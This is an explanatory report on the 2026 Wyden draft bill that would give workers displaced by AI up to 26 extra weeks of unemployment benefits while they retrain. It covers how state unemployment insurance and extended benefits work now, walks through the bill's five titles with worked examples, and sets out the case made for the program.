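# The 2026 Wyden proposal for 26 more weeks of unemployment benefits for AI-displaced workers who retrain

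## How unemployment benefits work in the United States today

Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon and three other Senate Democrats released a draft of the Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act on October 23, 2026. Title III of the bill would create Transition Wages, a payment for people who lose their jobs to artificial intelligence (AI) and train for different work. The payment would reportedly last up to 26 weeks beyond the unemployment benefits these workers can already draw.

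Existing benefits come from unemployment insurance (UI), the joint federal and state system that temporarily pays part of lost wages to people who lose covered jobs through no fault of their own. Payroll taxes on employers fund the system, which dates from the Social Security Act of 1935. Within the outline set by federal law, each state decides who qualifies, how much they get and for how long, so the country has 53 separate programs, counting the District of Columbia, Puerto Rico and the U.S. Virgin Islands. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Fundamentals of Unemployment Compensation* (2026), the system's two main objectives are to replace part of the wages of people who are involuntarily out of work and to steady the economy in recessions, not to retrain workers.

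### Who qualifies

To qualify, a claimant must have earned enough from covered work during a 12-month period before losing the job, called the base period. Each state sets its own minimum. In California, $1,300 in the claimant's highest-earning quarter is enough, while Washington State requires 680 hours of work, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Significant Provisions of State Unemployment Insurance Laws* (2026).

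The worker must also have lost the job through no fault of his or her own. States usually deny benefits to people who quit without good cause or were fired for misconduct. A layoff qualifies whatever the employer's reason, so a bookkeeper replaced by software has the same claim as one whose firm goes bankrupt. Eligibility under current law therefore does not depend on whether AI displaced the worker, whereas eligibility for the extra weeks in the Wyden draft would.

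To keep receiving benefits, claimants must be able to work, available for work and actively looking for it. They can lose benefits if they refuse suitable work without good cause. In Michigan, for example, claimants have had to report at least three separate work searches every week since July 19, 2026, according to the State of Michigan's *Updates to the MES Act are now in effect*.

The largest group these rules exclude is the self-employed, including independent contractors and many gig workers. They numbered an estimated 16.5 million in 2025, according to *What happens to U.S. workers without access to Unemployment Insurance*, a column from the Washington research organization Equitable Growth. The rules also exclude recent graduates looking for a first job, who have no earnings record, and many part-time workers, who have earned too little.

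### What a claimant receives each week

The weekly benefit amount is the payment for a full week of unemployment. Most states set it at half the claimant's former weekly wage, up to a ceiling. States commonly calculate it by dividing the claimant's wages in the highest-paid quarter of the base period by 26. A quarter has 13 weeks, so this gives half the average weekly wage for that quarter.

For well-paid workers, a state's maximum weekly benefit matters more than its benefit formula. Before any allowance for dependents, the maximum ranges from $235 in Mississippi to $1,152 in Washington State. A worker who earned a steady $1,500 a week would get about $750 a week in Washington, a replacement rate (the weekly benefit as a share of the former wage) of 50 percent. Mississippi's formula would also give $750, but the state's maximum limits the payment to $235, a replacement rate of less than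 16 percent. The average payment nationwide was $492.33 a week in the 12 months to July 31, 2026, according to the U.S. Department of Labor.

### How many weeks the benefit lasts

Regular benefits are the payments made under state law before any extension. A claimant's potential duration is the maximum number of weeks he or she can draw them. In most states, the longest potential duration is 26 weeks.

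The usual maximum of 26 weeks emerged from years of policy discussion rather than a single calculation, and states remain free to depart from it. *Why Every State Should Pay 26 Weeks of UI Benefits*, from the National Employment Law Project (NELP), an advocacy group for workers, traces the number to assumptions that Merrill Murray, a writer on unemployment insurance, identified in 1974. American policymakers preferred a definite number of weeks to paying for as long as a person stayed unemployed. They thought the number should bear some relation to how long the claimant had worked in the previous year. They also saw state programs as a remedy for short spells without work, and expected extensions to deal with recessions.

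Sixteen states now pay fewer than 26 weeks of benefits, according to *How Many Weeks of Unemployment Compensation Are Available?* by the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a research institute that generally favors a stronger safety net.

| Most weeks of regular benefits | States |
|---|---|
| 24 | Arizona, Montana |
| 21 | Idaho |
| 20 | Missouri, South Carolina |
| 16 | Iowa, Kansas, Kentucky, Oklahoma |
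| 14 | Alabama, Georgia |
| 12 | Arkansas, Florida, Louisiana, North Carolina, Tennessee |

Published lists differ for a few states. The Congressional Research Service lists Kentucky's low point as 12 weeks, while the Center and the Labor Department both list 16. The Center's table shows 16 weeks for Virginia, but its count of sixteen states leaves Virginia out, and the Labor Department lists the state's maximum as 26.

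In eleven of the sixteen states, the maximum number of weeks depends on conditions in the state, usually the unemployment rate, and falls when unemployment is low. Massachusetts also adjusts its maximum, raising it from 26 weeks to 30 when the annual unemployment rate in any of its metropolitan areas passes 5.1 percent, as has been the case since April 2025.

Even where the maximum is 26 weeks, many claimants get less. Only eight states and territories, along with the District of Columbia, give every claimant the full 26. Most of the others use a sliding scale. Texas caps total benefits at 27 percent of base-period wages. Someone who earned $1,000 a week there all year can draw $520 a week for the full 26 weeks, while someone who earned the same wage for only half the year can draw $520 a week for thirteen and a half weeks.

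Maximum total benefits vary widely because states differ in both how much they pay each week and how many weeks they pay. A claimant without dependents can collect at most $3,300 in regular benefits in Florida (12 weeks at $275) and nearly $30,000 in Washington State (26 weeks at $1,152).

### Extended benefits

Under a 1970 federal law, workers who have used up their regular benefits can receive further weeks of payments, called extended benefits, at the same weekly amount if unemployment in their state is high enough. The program switches on or off at several set levels of unemployment, called triggers, which are based on two rates. The insured unemployment rate is roughly the share of workers in jobs covered by unemployment insurance who are claiming benefits. The total unemployment rate is the one in the monthly jobs report. The Congressional Research Service's *Unemployment Insurance*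 (2026) sets out the rules as follows.

| Who applies it | Trigger | Extra weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Every state | Insured rate of at least 5%, and at least 120% of its average for the same 13 weeks in the two previous years | Up to 13 |
| States that choose it | Insured rate of at least 6%, whatever it was before | Up to 13 |
| States that choose it | Total rate of at least 6.5%, and at least 110% of the rate for the same period in either of the two previous years | Up to 13 |
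| The same states | Total rate of at least 8%, with the same 110% condition | Up to 20 |

A state that meets more than one trigger still gets at most 13 extra weeks, or 20 at the highest level. States with short regular benefits get fewer, because the ordinary extension cannot exceed half the state's regular maximum. In Florida, the limit is six weeks.

Claimants also face stricter conditions than on regular benefits. They need the equivalent of 20 weeks of full-time covered work in the base period, their job search must be "systematic and sustained", and suitable work means any work within their capabilities. When the state's rate drops below the trigger, payments stop immediately for everyone, including people who have just started their extra weeks.

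Extended benefits have not been available in any state since April 2022, and current figures are far from triggering them. The national insured unemployment rate was 1.2 percent in mid-May 2026, according to the U.S. Department of Labor, while the mandatory trigger is 5 percent. The total unemployment rate was 4.0 percent in November (Rainey 2026, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*). Even Puerto Rico, which had the highest rate in the Center's table, averaged only 6.1 percent in the three months to April. Most of the triggers also require unemployment to have risen, so a state where it has stayed high can fail the test once it was just as high in the earlier years used for comparison.

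In recessions, too, extended benefits have played a very limited role because of flawed triggers, according to Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era*. Congress has instead passed temporary extra benefits nine times since 1958, most recently in 2020.

The trigger for extended benefits depends on unemployment across a whole state, so it can stay off while people in a shrinking occupation search for months. In late 2026, new claims for benefits fell to 181,000 in a week, the lowest since 1969, but employers were hiring few people as well as firing few, as ABC News (2026) reported in *US unemployment claims tumble to 181,000, lowest since 1969*. The unemployment rate fell in November even though employers shed 6,000 jobs, because the labor force shrank by about 178,000, and people who stop looking for work no longer count as unemployed. In December 2025,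 when extended benefits were off everywhere, people jobless for 27 weeks or more made up just over a quarter of the unemployed, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *26.0 percent of the unemployed had been out of work 27 weeks* (2026).

### How many people UI reaches

Most unemployed Americans do not receive unemployment benefits. NELP's *Boosting Economic Resilience* found that only 27 percent received them in 2024, with state shares ranging from under 9 percent in Kentucky to nearly 59 percent in Minnesota. Figures for early 2026 suggest no improvement. NELP counted 1.85 million people on state benefits at the end of February, about 24 percent of the 7.57 million who were unemployed.

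The rules exclude some of the unemployed people who don't collect benefits, and others have run out of weeks. Many never apply. Equitable Growth cites a 2022 Bureau of Labor Statistics finding that almost three quarters of potentially eligible unemployed people had not claimed benefits, and points to confusion about the rules and a complicated application process. State practice also matters. In Florida, the unemployment rate rose from 3.4 to 4.3 percent over 2025, yet the number of people collecting benefits fell by nearly 13 percent.

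According to the U.S. Department of Labor, 36 percent of recipients used up their benefits in the 12 months to July 31, 2026, and the average time on benefits was just under 16 weeks. The 36 percent includes both Floridians who ran out after 12 weeks and New Yorkers who ran out after 26. It shows that using up benefits is common even when unemployment is low.

### Training while on benefits

People claiming unemployment benefits must usually be available for work, which is difficult for someone who is in class all day. Under the Federal Unemployment Tax Act, a state may not deny benefits for a week because the claimant spent it in approved training, or apply its usual rules on availability, job search and accepting work to the claimant for that week. The state agency decides which courses to approve.

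This protects benefits the claimant already has but adds no weeks, so a student and a job seeker with the same work history can receive benefits for the same number of weeks. It does not cover tuition.

Alabama adds five weeks to its regular maximum of 14 for claimants in a state-approved training program, and the U.S. Department of Labor notes that some other states also pay additional weeks to people who are continuing approved training. In one week of mid-May 2026, claimants nationwide filed for 3,599 weeks of state additional benefits, a category that includes more than training, compared with 1.65 million weeks of regular benefits, according to the department.

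Suppose a worker loses her job, qualifies for the maximum number of weeks of benefits in her state and, at the start of her third week on benefits, enters an approved 39-week course. In New York, her benefits cover the first 24 weeks of the course and leave 15 uncovered. In Alabama, with the five extra weeks, they cover 17 and leave 22. In Florida, they cover ten and leave 29. Extended benefits would help her only if her state's unemployment rate were high at the time. If she cannot live on savings or a partner's wage, she has to choose a shorter course, fit this one around a job, or drop out. If she had lost her job to AI, Transition Wages could reportedly pay her for up to 26 of the uncovered weeks. That would be enough to finish the course in New York or Alabama, but would leave her three weeks short in Florida.

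## What the draft bill would do

The *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act*, a draft U.S. Senate bill, has 33 sections in five titles. Most of the sections would change unemployment benefits for workers in general, not just those displaced by AI.

| Title | Sections | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| I | 19 | Federal minimums for regular benefits |
| II | 10 | Extended benefits |
| III | 2 | Transition Wages, and a pilot program of scholarships |
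| IV | 1 | A jobseeker's allowance |
| V | 1 | How unemployment benefits count toward a tax credit |

Title III is the part aimed at workers who lose their jobs to AI. Title I would also affect them because it would change how much regular benefits pay and how long they last, and Transition Wages would be added to those benefits.

### Title I: higher minimums for regular benefits

States would keep running their own programs but have less freedom to set the terms. The draft would add conditions to section 3304(a) of the Internal Revenue Code, which lists what a state's unemployment law must contain. Employers in a state that meets the conditions receive a credit against most of their federal unemployment tax, so a state that refused the new minimums would risk a large tax increase for its employers.

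Section 101 would require every state to offer at least 26 weeks of regular benefits. Sixteen states now offer fewer. In Florida, the longer duration alone would raise the maximum total benefit from $3,300 to $7,150.

The same section would forbid the sliding scales that give some claimants fewer than 26 weeks of benefits. At the current weekly amount, a Texan who earned $1,000 a week for half the year could draw a total of $13,520 instead of $7,020.

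Most states now aim to replace half of a claimant's former wage. Section 102 would require them to pay at least 75 percent of weekly earnings, averaged over the 13 weeks of the claimant's best quarter in the base period, up to the state's maximum. Section 103 would require that maximum to be at least two thirds of the state's average weekly wage. The Secretary of Labor would determine the average each October for claims starting the next year, so the minimum allowed for the cap would rise as wages rose.

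A worker who earned $19,500 in her best quarter averaged $1,500 a week. The bill's formula takes 75 percent of her wages for that quarter and divides by 13, which gives $1,125 a week. But if the average weekly wage in her state is $1,350 and the state sets its maximum benefit at the bill's floor of two-thirds of that average, she would receive $900 a week. That is 60 percent of her earlier wage and comes to $23,400 over 26 weeks. The usual formula today would give her $750 a week, or less in a state with a low maximum.

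The table shows what people on other wages would receive in the same state, assuming steady earnings.

| Former weekly wage | 75% of wage | Weekly benefit | Replacement rate | Total over 26 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $600 | $450 | $450 | 75% | $11,700 |
| $1,200 | $900 | $900 | 75% | $23,400 |
| $1,500 | $1,125 | $900 | 60% | $23,400 |
| $3,000 | $2,250 | $900 | 30% | $23,400 |

In a state whose maximum benefit is at the floor, anyone paid more than eight ninths of the average wage ($1,200 in this example) would get less than 75 percent of their pay. Well-paid workers would therefore still face a steep drop in income. This matters for a bill about AI because job cuts linked to AI have so far been mostly in technology, according to *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* (Blake, 2026).

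For people with uneven earnings, the benefit would replace a larger share of average pay than the table shows, because the formula uses only the best quarter. If the worker with the $19,500 quarter had earned half as much in each of the other three, she would have averaged about $938 a week over the year, and a $900 benefit would replace 96 percent of that.

The effect would also differ by state. Washington's maximum weekly benefit is already $1,152, so a worker there who had earned $1,500 a week would receive the full $1,125, $375 more than now. Mississippi's maximum of $235 would meet the new test only if the state's average wage were about $350 a week, or less than $9 an hour for full-time work.

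Under Section 104, states could no longer deny benefits to claimants only because they want part-time jobs, as long as they are looking for at least 20 hours a week or half their usual hours, whichever is less. Someone who used to work 30 hours a week could look for a 15-hour job.

Claimants who find some work while still looking for more could keep part of their benefits. The state would have to ignore earnings of up to a third of the weekly benefit amount. If the worker with the $900 benefit earned $500 in a week, the state would ignore the first $300. If it deducted the other $200 dollar for dollar, she would receive $700 in benefits, for a total of $1,200 that week. If this rule also applied to Transition Wages, it would help people who work part-time while they study.

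Section 105 would let more people meet the earnings test. Many states leave the most recently completed quarter out of the base period, which hurts people who started work recently. The draft would require states to count that quarter, at least for claimants who would otherwise fail the test. If claimants fell short because of illness or unpaid medical, parental or caregiving leave, the state would have to look back at least four more quarters.

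Title I has fourteen other sections. One would eliminate the waiting week, the unpaid first week that many states impose on new claims. Others cover good reasons for quitting a job, victims of violence or harassment, student workers, allowances for dependents, labor disputes, and the definition of suitable work. Section 111 covers short-time compensation, which pays partial benefits to workers whose employer cuts their hours instead of laying some of them off.

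Sections 101 to 104 would take effect in each state when the state changed its own rules to comply or on January 1, 2028, whichever came first. Workers in some states might therefore see no change until 2028.

### Title II: longer benefits when unemployment is high

Title II would rewrite the extended benefits program, and the federal government would pay its full cost. One section would change the triggers, and another would increase the number of weeks available when unemployment is high. A third deals with claimants who still have weeks left when their state's extended period ends. Under current law, they lose those weeks immediately.

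Benefits could last 52 weeks if unemployment reached 8.5 percent, Blake reports. CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026) also describes benefits doubling to 52 weeks if the jobless rate jumps. In both accounts, the 52 weeks include regular benefits.

The bill would add fewer weeks in many states than "doubling" suggests, because extended benefits already exist. In a state with 26 weeks of regular benefits, claimants can now get up to 39 weeks when the ordinary trigger is on. If the state has adopted the optional triggers, they can get up to 46 weeks at the highest level of unemployment, so a 52-week limit would add six. The gain would be much greater in Florida, where claimants can now get up to 18 weeks, made up of 12 weeks of regular benefits and the ordinary extension of six.

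The 52 weeks under Title II are unrelated to retraining. They are easy to confuse with Transition Wages, which could also bring a worker to 52 weeks by adding up to 26 weeks to 26 weeks of regular benefits.

| | Extended benefits (Title II) | Transition Wages (Title III) |
|---|---|---|
| Who could claim | Anyone who has used up regular benefits | Workers displaced by AI or other technology |
| Must the claimant retrain? | No | Yes |
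| Must unemployment be high? | Yes, 8.5% for the full 52 weeks | No such condition reported |
| Total with 26 regular weeks | Up to 52 weeks | Up to 52 weeks |

If a company replaced a bookkeeper with software in a state with low unemployment, Title II would give her no extra weeks of benefits, but she could get them through Transition Wages if she retrained. A salesman whose store closed for lack of customers in a deep recession could draw extended benefits without retraining, but he would not qualify for Transition Wages because he did not lose his job to technology.

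A worker displaced by AI during a recession might meet both sets of conditions. If she could draw one payment after the other, she would have 78 weeks of support. Neither Wyden's announcement nor Blake's article explains whether the draft allows this.

### Title III: Transition Wages and scholarships

Section 301 would create the Transition Wage program. Wyden's announcement, *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (Senate Finance Committee, 2026), outlines the program's purpose but omits most of its terms.

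The announcement describes eligible workers as those displaced by "AI disruption". Blake describes a broader group, people whose jobs have been displaced by "technological change". A supermarket cashier who loses her job to self-checkout machines would fit Blake's description but perhaps not the announcement's. Her claim would depend on the definition in Section 301 and on the evidence required to show why she lost her job. Neither the announcement nor Blake's article gives a test for this, or a minimum for past earnings or time in the job.

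It is also unclear how the program would treat people outside regular unemployment insurance. A freelance illustrator who loses her clients to image generators has been displaced by AI in the ordinary sense, but she has no regular benefits for Transition Wages to extend. She might have to rely on the jobseeker's allowance in Title IV instead.

The announcement mentions both "education" and "retraining", so college courses might qualify as training alongside vocational ones. It does not list acceptable courses, give a minimum number of study hours or specify who would approve a course. Under the existing rules on approved training, the state agency decides whether to approve a course.

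The announcement also gives "higher-paying jobs" as the goal of the training. If this were a condition of receiving benefits, some displaced workers would struggle to meet it. For example, a software developer who earned $3,000 a week would find few courses that lead to better pay. If it is not a condition, a course leading to a steady job at a lower wage could also qualify.

Neither account gives the weekly rate for Transition Wages, which, despite the name, could be well below what a worker used to earn. The simplest arrangement would be to continue the worker's regular weekly benefit. The worker with the $900 benefit would then receive another $23,400 over 26 weeks, for a total of $46,800. If Transition Wages paid half as much, her total would be $35,100.

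Blake's phrase "additional weeks" suggests that Transition Wages would start once regular benefits ran out, though she does not report a rule on this. The order would affect workers after they finish their courses. If regular benefits came first, the worker who begins a 39-week course in her third week on benefits in New York would need only 15 weeks of Transition Wages to finish it, leaving 11 unused. If those 11 weeks were available only to people in training, she would have no income while she looked for a job. If she could draw Transition Wages first, she would still have regular benefits left for her search.

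Title I would also help her if she lived in Florida, because Section 101's requirement of 26 weeks of regular benefits would close the three-week gap that Transition Wages alone would leave.

Wyden's announcement does not name an agency to run the program. State unemployment agencies are the obvious candidates because they already pay benefits and approve courses. But if they also had to judge whether AI had displaced a worker, that would be a new kind of decision for them, and 53 separate programs might decide it differently.

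Section 302 would set up a "transition scholarship pilot program". Blake, citing the congressional news outlet Roll Call, describes it as tuition assistance for workers enrolled in job training. Income support alone is of limited use to someone who cannot pay for the course. But because the program would be a pilot, some people who qualified for Transition Wages might not get a scholarship. Neither Blake nor the announcement gives the size of the scholarships, the number of places or the length of the pilot.

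### Would Transition Wages last 26 weeks or two years?

In Newsweek, Blake gives two different figures for how long the bill would support people in retraining. She first reports that displaced workers could receive up to 26 more weeks of benefits, linking to a news story carried by Yahoo. She then cites Roll Call for up to two years of income support during retraining, as if this were a further benefit. Both figures are secondhand, and Wyden's announcement gives no duration. Newsweek discloses that its staff used an AI assistant to produce the story.

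The draft seems unlikely to contain a separate two-year program, because the only programs its table of contents lists under Title III are Transition Wages and the scholarship pilot. Roll Call's figure therefore probably refers to Transition Wages, alone or combined with other benefits.

The combined total is hard to reproduce from the other figures in the coverage. Regular benefits, extended benefits and Transition Wages, at 26 weeks each, add up to 78 weeks, or a year and a half. The sum would reach 104 weeks, or two years, if extended benefits alone could last 52 weeks, but that would contradict the accounts in which 52 weeks is the total. Section 301 may instead set a basic limit of 26 weeks and allow more for longer courses.

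The number of weeks would determine what people could study. With 26 weeks of regular benefits and 26 of Transition Wages, a worker who enrolled at once could complete a course of up to a year, long enough for many vocational certificates. An associate degree usually takes two years of full-time study, so her support would run out about halfway through. Two years of support could last until she finished. At $900 a week, Transition Wages could cost $93,600 per worker over 104 weeks, compared with $23,400 over 26.

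The rest of the coverage gives no reason to prefer the two-year figure, and 26 weeks is the more cautious assumption. But the 26-week figure also comes from press coverage, so the text of Section 301 would take precedence if it differs.

### Titles IV and V: a jobseeker's allowance and a tax change

Title IV would create a jobseeker's allowance so that "no one falls through the cracks, including gig workers", according to the Senate Finance Committee announcement. The allowance would be separate from Transition Wages, and nothing in the announcement ties it to retraining or AI. It could reach many self-employed people who cannot get regular benefits. The announcement does not give the amount or the number of weeks.

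According to the announcement, the bill would also expand the types of workers that regular unemployment insurance covers, so some gig workers might move into the regular system instead. Section 113, headed "Employee status", is the most likely place for that change. A driver legally classed as an employee could build up a claim to regular benefits, and might then have a clearer route to Transition Wages as well.

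Title V's only section covers how unemployment benefits count toward the earned income credit, a federal tax credit for workers with low and moderate incomes. The credit depends on earnings from work, which do not include unemployment benefits. A worker who spends most of a year on benefits can therefore lose some or all of the credit just when her income has fallen. The title's heading, "Tax fairness for displaced workers", suggests the sponsors want to reduce that loss.

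### The earlier bill behind the draft

Much of the draft predates the current worry about AI and jobs. Wyden's announcement describes it as an expansion of the Unemployment Insurance Modernization and Recession Readiness Act (S. 2312), which he introduced on July 16, 2025, and which is still in committee. According to the bill tracker LegisTrack's *Unemployment Insurance Modernization and Recession Readiness Act* (2025), the bill's aims include making support in recessions more generous and more automatic, and making benefits consistent across states. The bill would also create a jobseeker's allowance and support self-employment and short-time work.

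These aims correspond closely to Titles I, II and IV of the new draft, but the announcement describes Transition Wages as a new program. Someone could reasonably support the older reforms as preparation for a recession while doubting the case for a special payment to workers displaced by AI, or the reverse. Congress could also pass Title III alone, but Transition Wages would then add to regular benefits that still ran out after 12 weeks in some states.

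### Where the bill stands

News reports differ on whether Wyden has introduced the bill. CBS News says he has. Blake says so too at the start of her article, but later calls it draft legislation. Wyden's announcement uses the word "draft". The U.S. Senate text contains the standard line that he "introduced the following bill", but the spaces for the bill number and the committee are blank. The text released on October 23 therefore appears to be a draft ready for introduction.

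Three groups have endorsed the bill: the National Employment Law Project; the Economic Security Project, which campaigns for cash support for families; and Employ America, which promotes full-employment policies. Wyden released a separate draft tax on data centers on the same day to help pay for assistance to workers.

The bill has almost no time left in this Congress, which ends on January 3, 2027. Congress is still passing laws in the session after the election, but the Republican majority controls what comes to a vote. *Lame duck Congress passes permitting reform* (McIntosh, 2026) reports that most Democrats opposed the permitting bill that passed in early December. Any bill that has not passed by January 3 lapses, including S. 2312, so Wyden would have to introduce his proposals again in the new Congress.

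When the draft came out in October, Blake wrote that it faced long odds in the Republican-controlled Finance Committee. Democrats then won both houses in the November midterms and will take control in January, according to *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), from the law firm WilmerHale. The bill's chances should improve then. Wyden, the committee's senior Democrat, is in line to become its chairman, which would let him schedule hearings and votes on the bill.

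Even with a Democratic majority in Congress, President Trump could veto the bill, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of both houses. The bill would also compete for attention with other bills on AI and jobs, many of which would create training programs, as CBS News reports. If the new Congress did pass it late in 2027, states would have only weeks to rewrite their unemployment laws before the January 1, 2028 deadline, unless the sponsors moved the date.

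## The case for paying displaced workers while they retrain

Supporters of the Wyden draft argue that today's unemployment benefits suit people who are between jobs better than people whose line of work is disappearing. In the Senate Finance Committee announcement, Wyden calls the existing support "brittle and out of date" and says Congress needs to update it before the next economic crisis. Put together, the statements of sponsors, endorsers and other supporters make an argument in five steps:

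1. Some workers who lose their jobs to AI will need a new occupation, because employers need fewer people in the old one.
2. Learning a new occupation often takes longer than regular benefits last.
3. Without an income, these workers will run down their savings or take the first worse-paid job they can get.
4. A program that exists before job losses mount will work better than one Congress improvises afterwards.
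5. The public should help these workers change occupation.

The first four are claims of fact, while the fifth is a judgment about what society owes displaced workers. Someone could accept the first four and still think that workers or their former employers should bear the cost of retraining.

### When the old occupation is shrinking

A bookkeeper whose firm goes bankrupt can apply for bookkeeping jobs at other firms. If software is taking over bookkeeping everywhere, she will find fewer openings and more applicants for each, and a longer search may not help. Michael Ryan, a personal finance expert whom Blake interviewed, likes the proposal because it takes into account that "finding another job and rebuilding a career are two very different problems". He expects AI to create jobs too, but perhaps in other places, at different pay and for different people.

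Researchers could test this step by checking whether displaced workers return to their old occupations, and how much pay they lose if they don't. The evidence so far is thin. NELP's *A Vetted Solution to Potential AI Job Loss* concedes that AI has not yet caused widespread job losses. But according to The New York Times' *The Federal Safety Net Isn't Ready for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), economists have become more convinced that AI will displace workers in particular fields, even if overall unemployment rises little. In March 2026, layoffs rose more in the information sector, one of the fastest to adopt AI, than in the economy as a whole. If losses stay concentrated, they may never raise unemployment enough to trigger extended benefits.

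One of the bill's endorsers is skeptical about retraining. Michele Evermore is a senior policy fellow at NELP, which published her policy brief, *AI is New. The Challenge of Mass Unemployment Isn't*, a month before the draft came out. Evermore (2026) writes that unemployed people need "less retraining and more reframing of their skill sets". She would rather rebuild the Employment Service, a federal and state job-placement service dating from 1933, than sign up large numbers of people for long courses. With good advice, the bookkeeper might move into payroll or insurance claims without going back to school.

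If most displaced workers can change jobs that way, the first step of the argument applies only to a minority, and few people would need Transition Wages. NELP endorsed the October bill anyway. But it had already applauded Wyden's earlier bill, which did not include Transition Wages, so it may have endorsed the October draft more for its other provisions than for Title III.

### Why regular benefits may run out too soon

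The New York Times reports that unemployment benefits are too small and too short to support displaced workers while they train for other careers. Rebecca Dixon, the president of NELP, welcomed the earlier bill and complained more broadly that a growing number of states have cut benefits to so few weeks that workers lose support long before they find new jobs.

Workers also use up weeks of benefits before they decide to retrain, because most people look first for work in the field they know. The bookkeeper might spend ten weeks applying for bookkeeping jobs before she gives up and enrolls in a course.

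| | Weeks left when she enrolls | With 26 weeks of Transition Wages |
|---|---|---|
| New York (26 regular weeks) | 16 | 42 |
| Florida (12 regular weeks) | 2 | 28 |
| Florida, if Title I also passed | 16 | 42 |

A displaced worker in New York could take a 39-week course only if she received Transition Wages. In Florida, she would also need Title I. This assumes that the bill sets no early deadline for enrolling.

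Regular unemployment benefits would run out before a worker finished a certificate that takes most of a year, but they would cover a 12-week course that begins promptly in a state with 26 weeks of benefits. How much the extra weeks matter therefore depends on whether the longer courses lead to better jobs than the short ones. The record of earlier training programs is the best guide to that.

The argument for more weeks also assumes that the worker already has benefits, but many of those most exposed to AI may have none. The New York Times reports that recent graduates are likely to be among the first affected and that many economists expect AI to push more people into gig and contract work. Senator Michael Bennet, a co-sponsor of the draft, raised the same problem well before it had much to do with AI. He said in *Bennet, Wyden, Beyer, Colleagues Introduce Bicameral Bill to Overhaul Unemployment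 Insurance* (2023) that low-wage workers, caregivers and the self-employed often have no protection when they lose a job. For these groups, the jobseeker's allowance and the wider coverage rules matter more than another 26 weeks.

### What people do without an income

Ryan told Blake that income during retraining could help families avoid draining their retirement savings, going into debt or accepting a much lower-paying job "out of desperation". An essay in Common Dreams, a progressive news site, makes a similar case for unemployment insurance in general, calling it "economic infrastructure" that gives people time to look for good jobs.

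Suppose the bookkeeper used to earn $1,200 a week and could start a job tomorrow at $800. If 26 weeks of training would get her a job at $1,100, she would earn $300 a week more, or $15,600 a year. Supporting her during the training at $900 a week would cost $23,400, which her extra pay would match after a year and a half. But she would also give up $20,800 in wages from the job she turned down, and someone would have to pay for the course. If the training didn't raise her pay, the program would only have delayed the $800 job by six months.

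Economists can test whether longer benefits lead to better-paid jobs by comparing the later wages of people who had longer and shorter benefits. They can also compare how long each group stayed out of work, since any gain in pay has to be weighed against any extra time without a job.

Workers who run out of benefits also have less to fall back on than they did two years ago. The New York Times and Equitable Growth both note that the 2025 tax law made it harder for people without jobs to get food assistance or Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes.

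NELP also argues that every dollar of unemployment benefits generates nearly two dollars of activity in local communities. This supports Title II better than Title III, because extra spending helps the economy most in a recession, when workers and businesses are idle.

### Why supporters want to act before the job losses come

Nobody knows how many jobs AI will eliminate, or how fast, and supporters regard that uncertainty as a reason to legislate now. Evermore argues that policymakers can act without knowing either, and Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* calls the uncertainty "no excuse" for failing to help workers today. Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer, takes the same view in endorsing a different proposal, Senator Mark Kelly's *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026). Goldman spent his early career building internet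 platforms and says policy arrived "years after the consequences did".

A standing program would cost little if the job losses never came, because few people would qualify. This is only true if the bill defines displacement narrowly. If any worker who lost a job to "technological change" could claim benefits, the program would have many claimants from its first day.

Most of the evidence for acting early comes from the pandemic. In March 2020, new claims for unemployment benefits jumped from 211,000 a week to 6.6 million, nearly ten times the previous record, set in 1982. Evermore writes that by then it was too late for the thorough reforms that bipartisan commissions had recommended in 1980 and 1996. Congress instead added three temporary programs. One covered people who didn't qualify for regular benefits, another provided more weeks of benefits, and the third added $600 to each weekly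 payment.

Evermore considers these programs a remarkable success. They paid 53 million people a total of $850 billion, and she credits them with helping to make the economic shock short. Her criticism is of how much went wrong because states had to build the programs in the middle of the crisis:

- Nearly every state computer system for unemployment benefits crashed under the volume of claims and the work of adding new programs. Criminals soon exploited the weak safeguards as well.
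- The $600 supplement expired in July 2020. President Trump announced a replacement on August 8, but it ran out of money on September 5, before half the states had it working.
- Congress did not agree on a longer extension until December. Trump signed it just before the deadline, and payments still paused while states reprogrammed their systems.

Transition Wages would depend on why someone was out of work, as did the program for excluded workers, which paid only people who were out of work because of COVID-19. Several states asked for the reason only on the initial claim, until the Labor Department told them in the fall that they needed an answer for every week. They then had to go back to everyone they had paid that year. People who did not reply counted as overpaid, even if they had never received the question. Congress would do well to decide what proof to require for Transition Wages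 before the first claim arrives.

The other problem was the order of payments. In 2021 some claimants had to finish their extended benefits before returning to the temporary program that added weeks of benefits. The weekly amount was the same in both, so they lost nothing, but the rule confused claimants and states. A worker who qualified for regular benefits, extended benefits and Transition Wages would have three kinds of payment to put in order.

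The pandemic evidence is good support for repairing the basic system in advance, but less clearly supports a new benefit. Evermore's main conclusion is that adding programs to a broken system does not work and that Congress cannot avoid comprehensive reform. The Wyden draft combines such a reform with a new program. If Congress passed Title III without the reform, it would be doing roughly what she warns against.

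AI may also displace workers far more gradually than the pandemic did. Congress would then have more time to respond, which weakens the case for hurrying. But it might also have less reason to act, because temporary benefits usually follow an obvious recession, and a slow decline in a few occupations might never cause one. After the pandemic, Wyden helped lead a failed effort to expand the unemployment system permanently. In a statement from the Senate Finance Committee (2023), he was still urging Congress to be ready for the next downturn, "whether it be years from now or decades from now".

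The history of Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) suggests that passing a law early does not guarantee it will help. TAA gave income support and training to workers who lost jobs to foreign trade. Congress created it in the early 1960s, decades before the surge of imports from China. The New York Times reports that it helped some workers into new careers, but that limited funding and strict eligibility rules kept it from reaching many others. Congress let it expire in 2022. Short-time compensation also existed before the pandemic, but Evermore regrets that employers did not know about it or use it fully.

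### What society owes displaced workers

In his May interview with The New York Times, Wyden made a moral case for the program, saying Congress had to show working families that it would not let their livelihoods "be run over roughshod". His argument rests on the view that it is unfair for people who did nothing to cause a change in the economy to bear most of its cost. Studies of benefits or training cannot prove or disprove that view.

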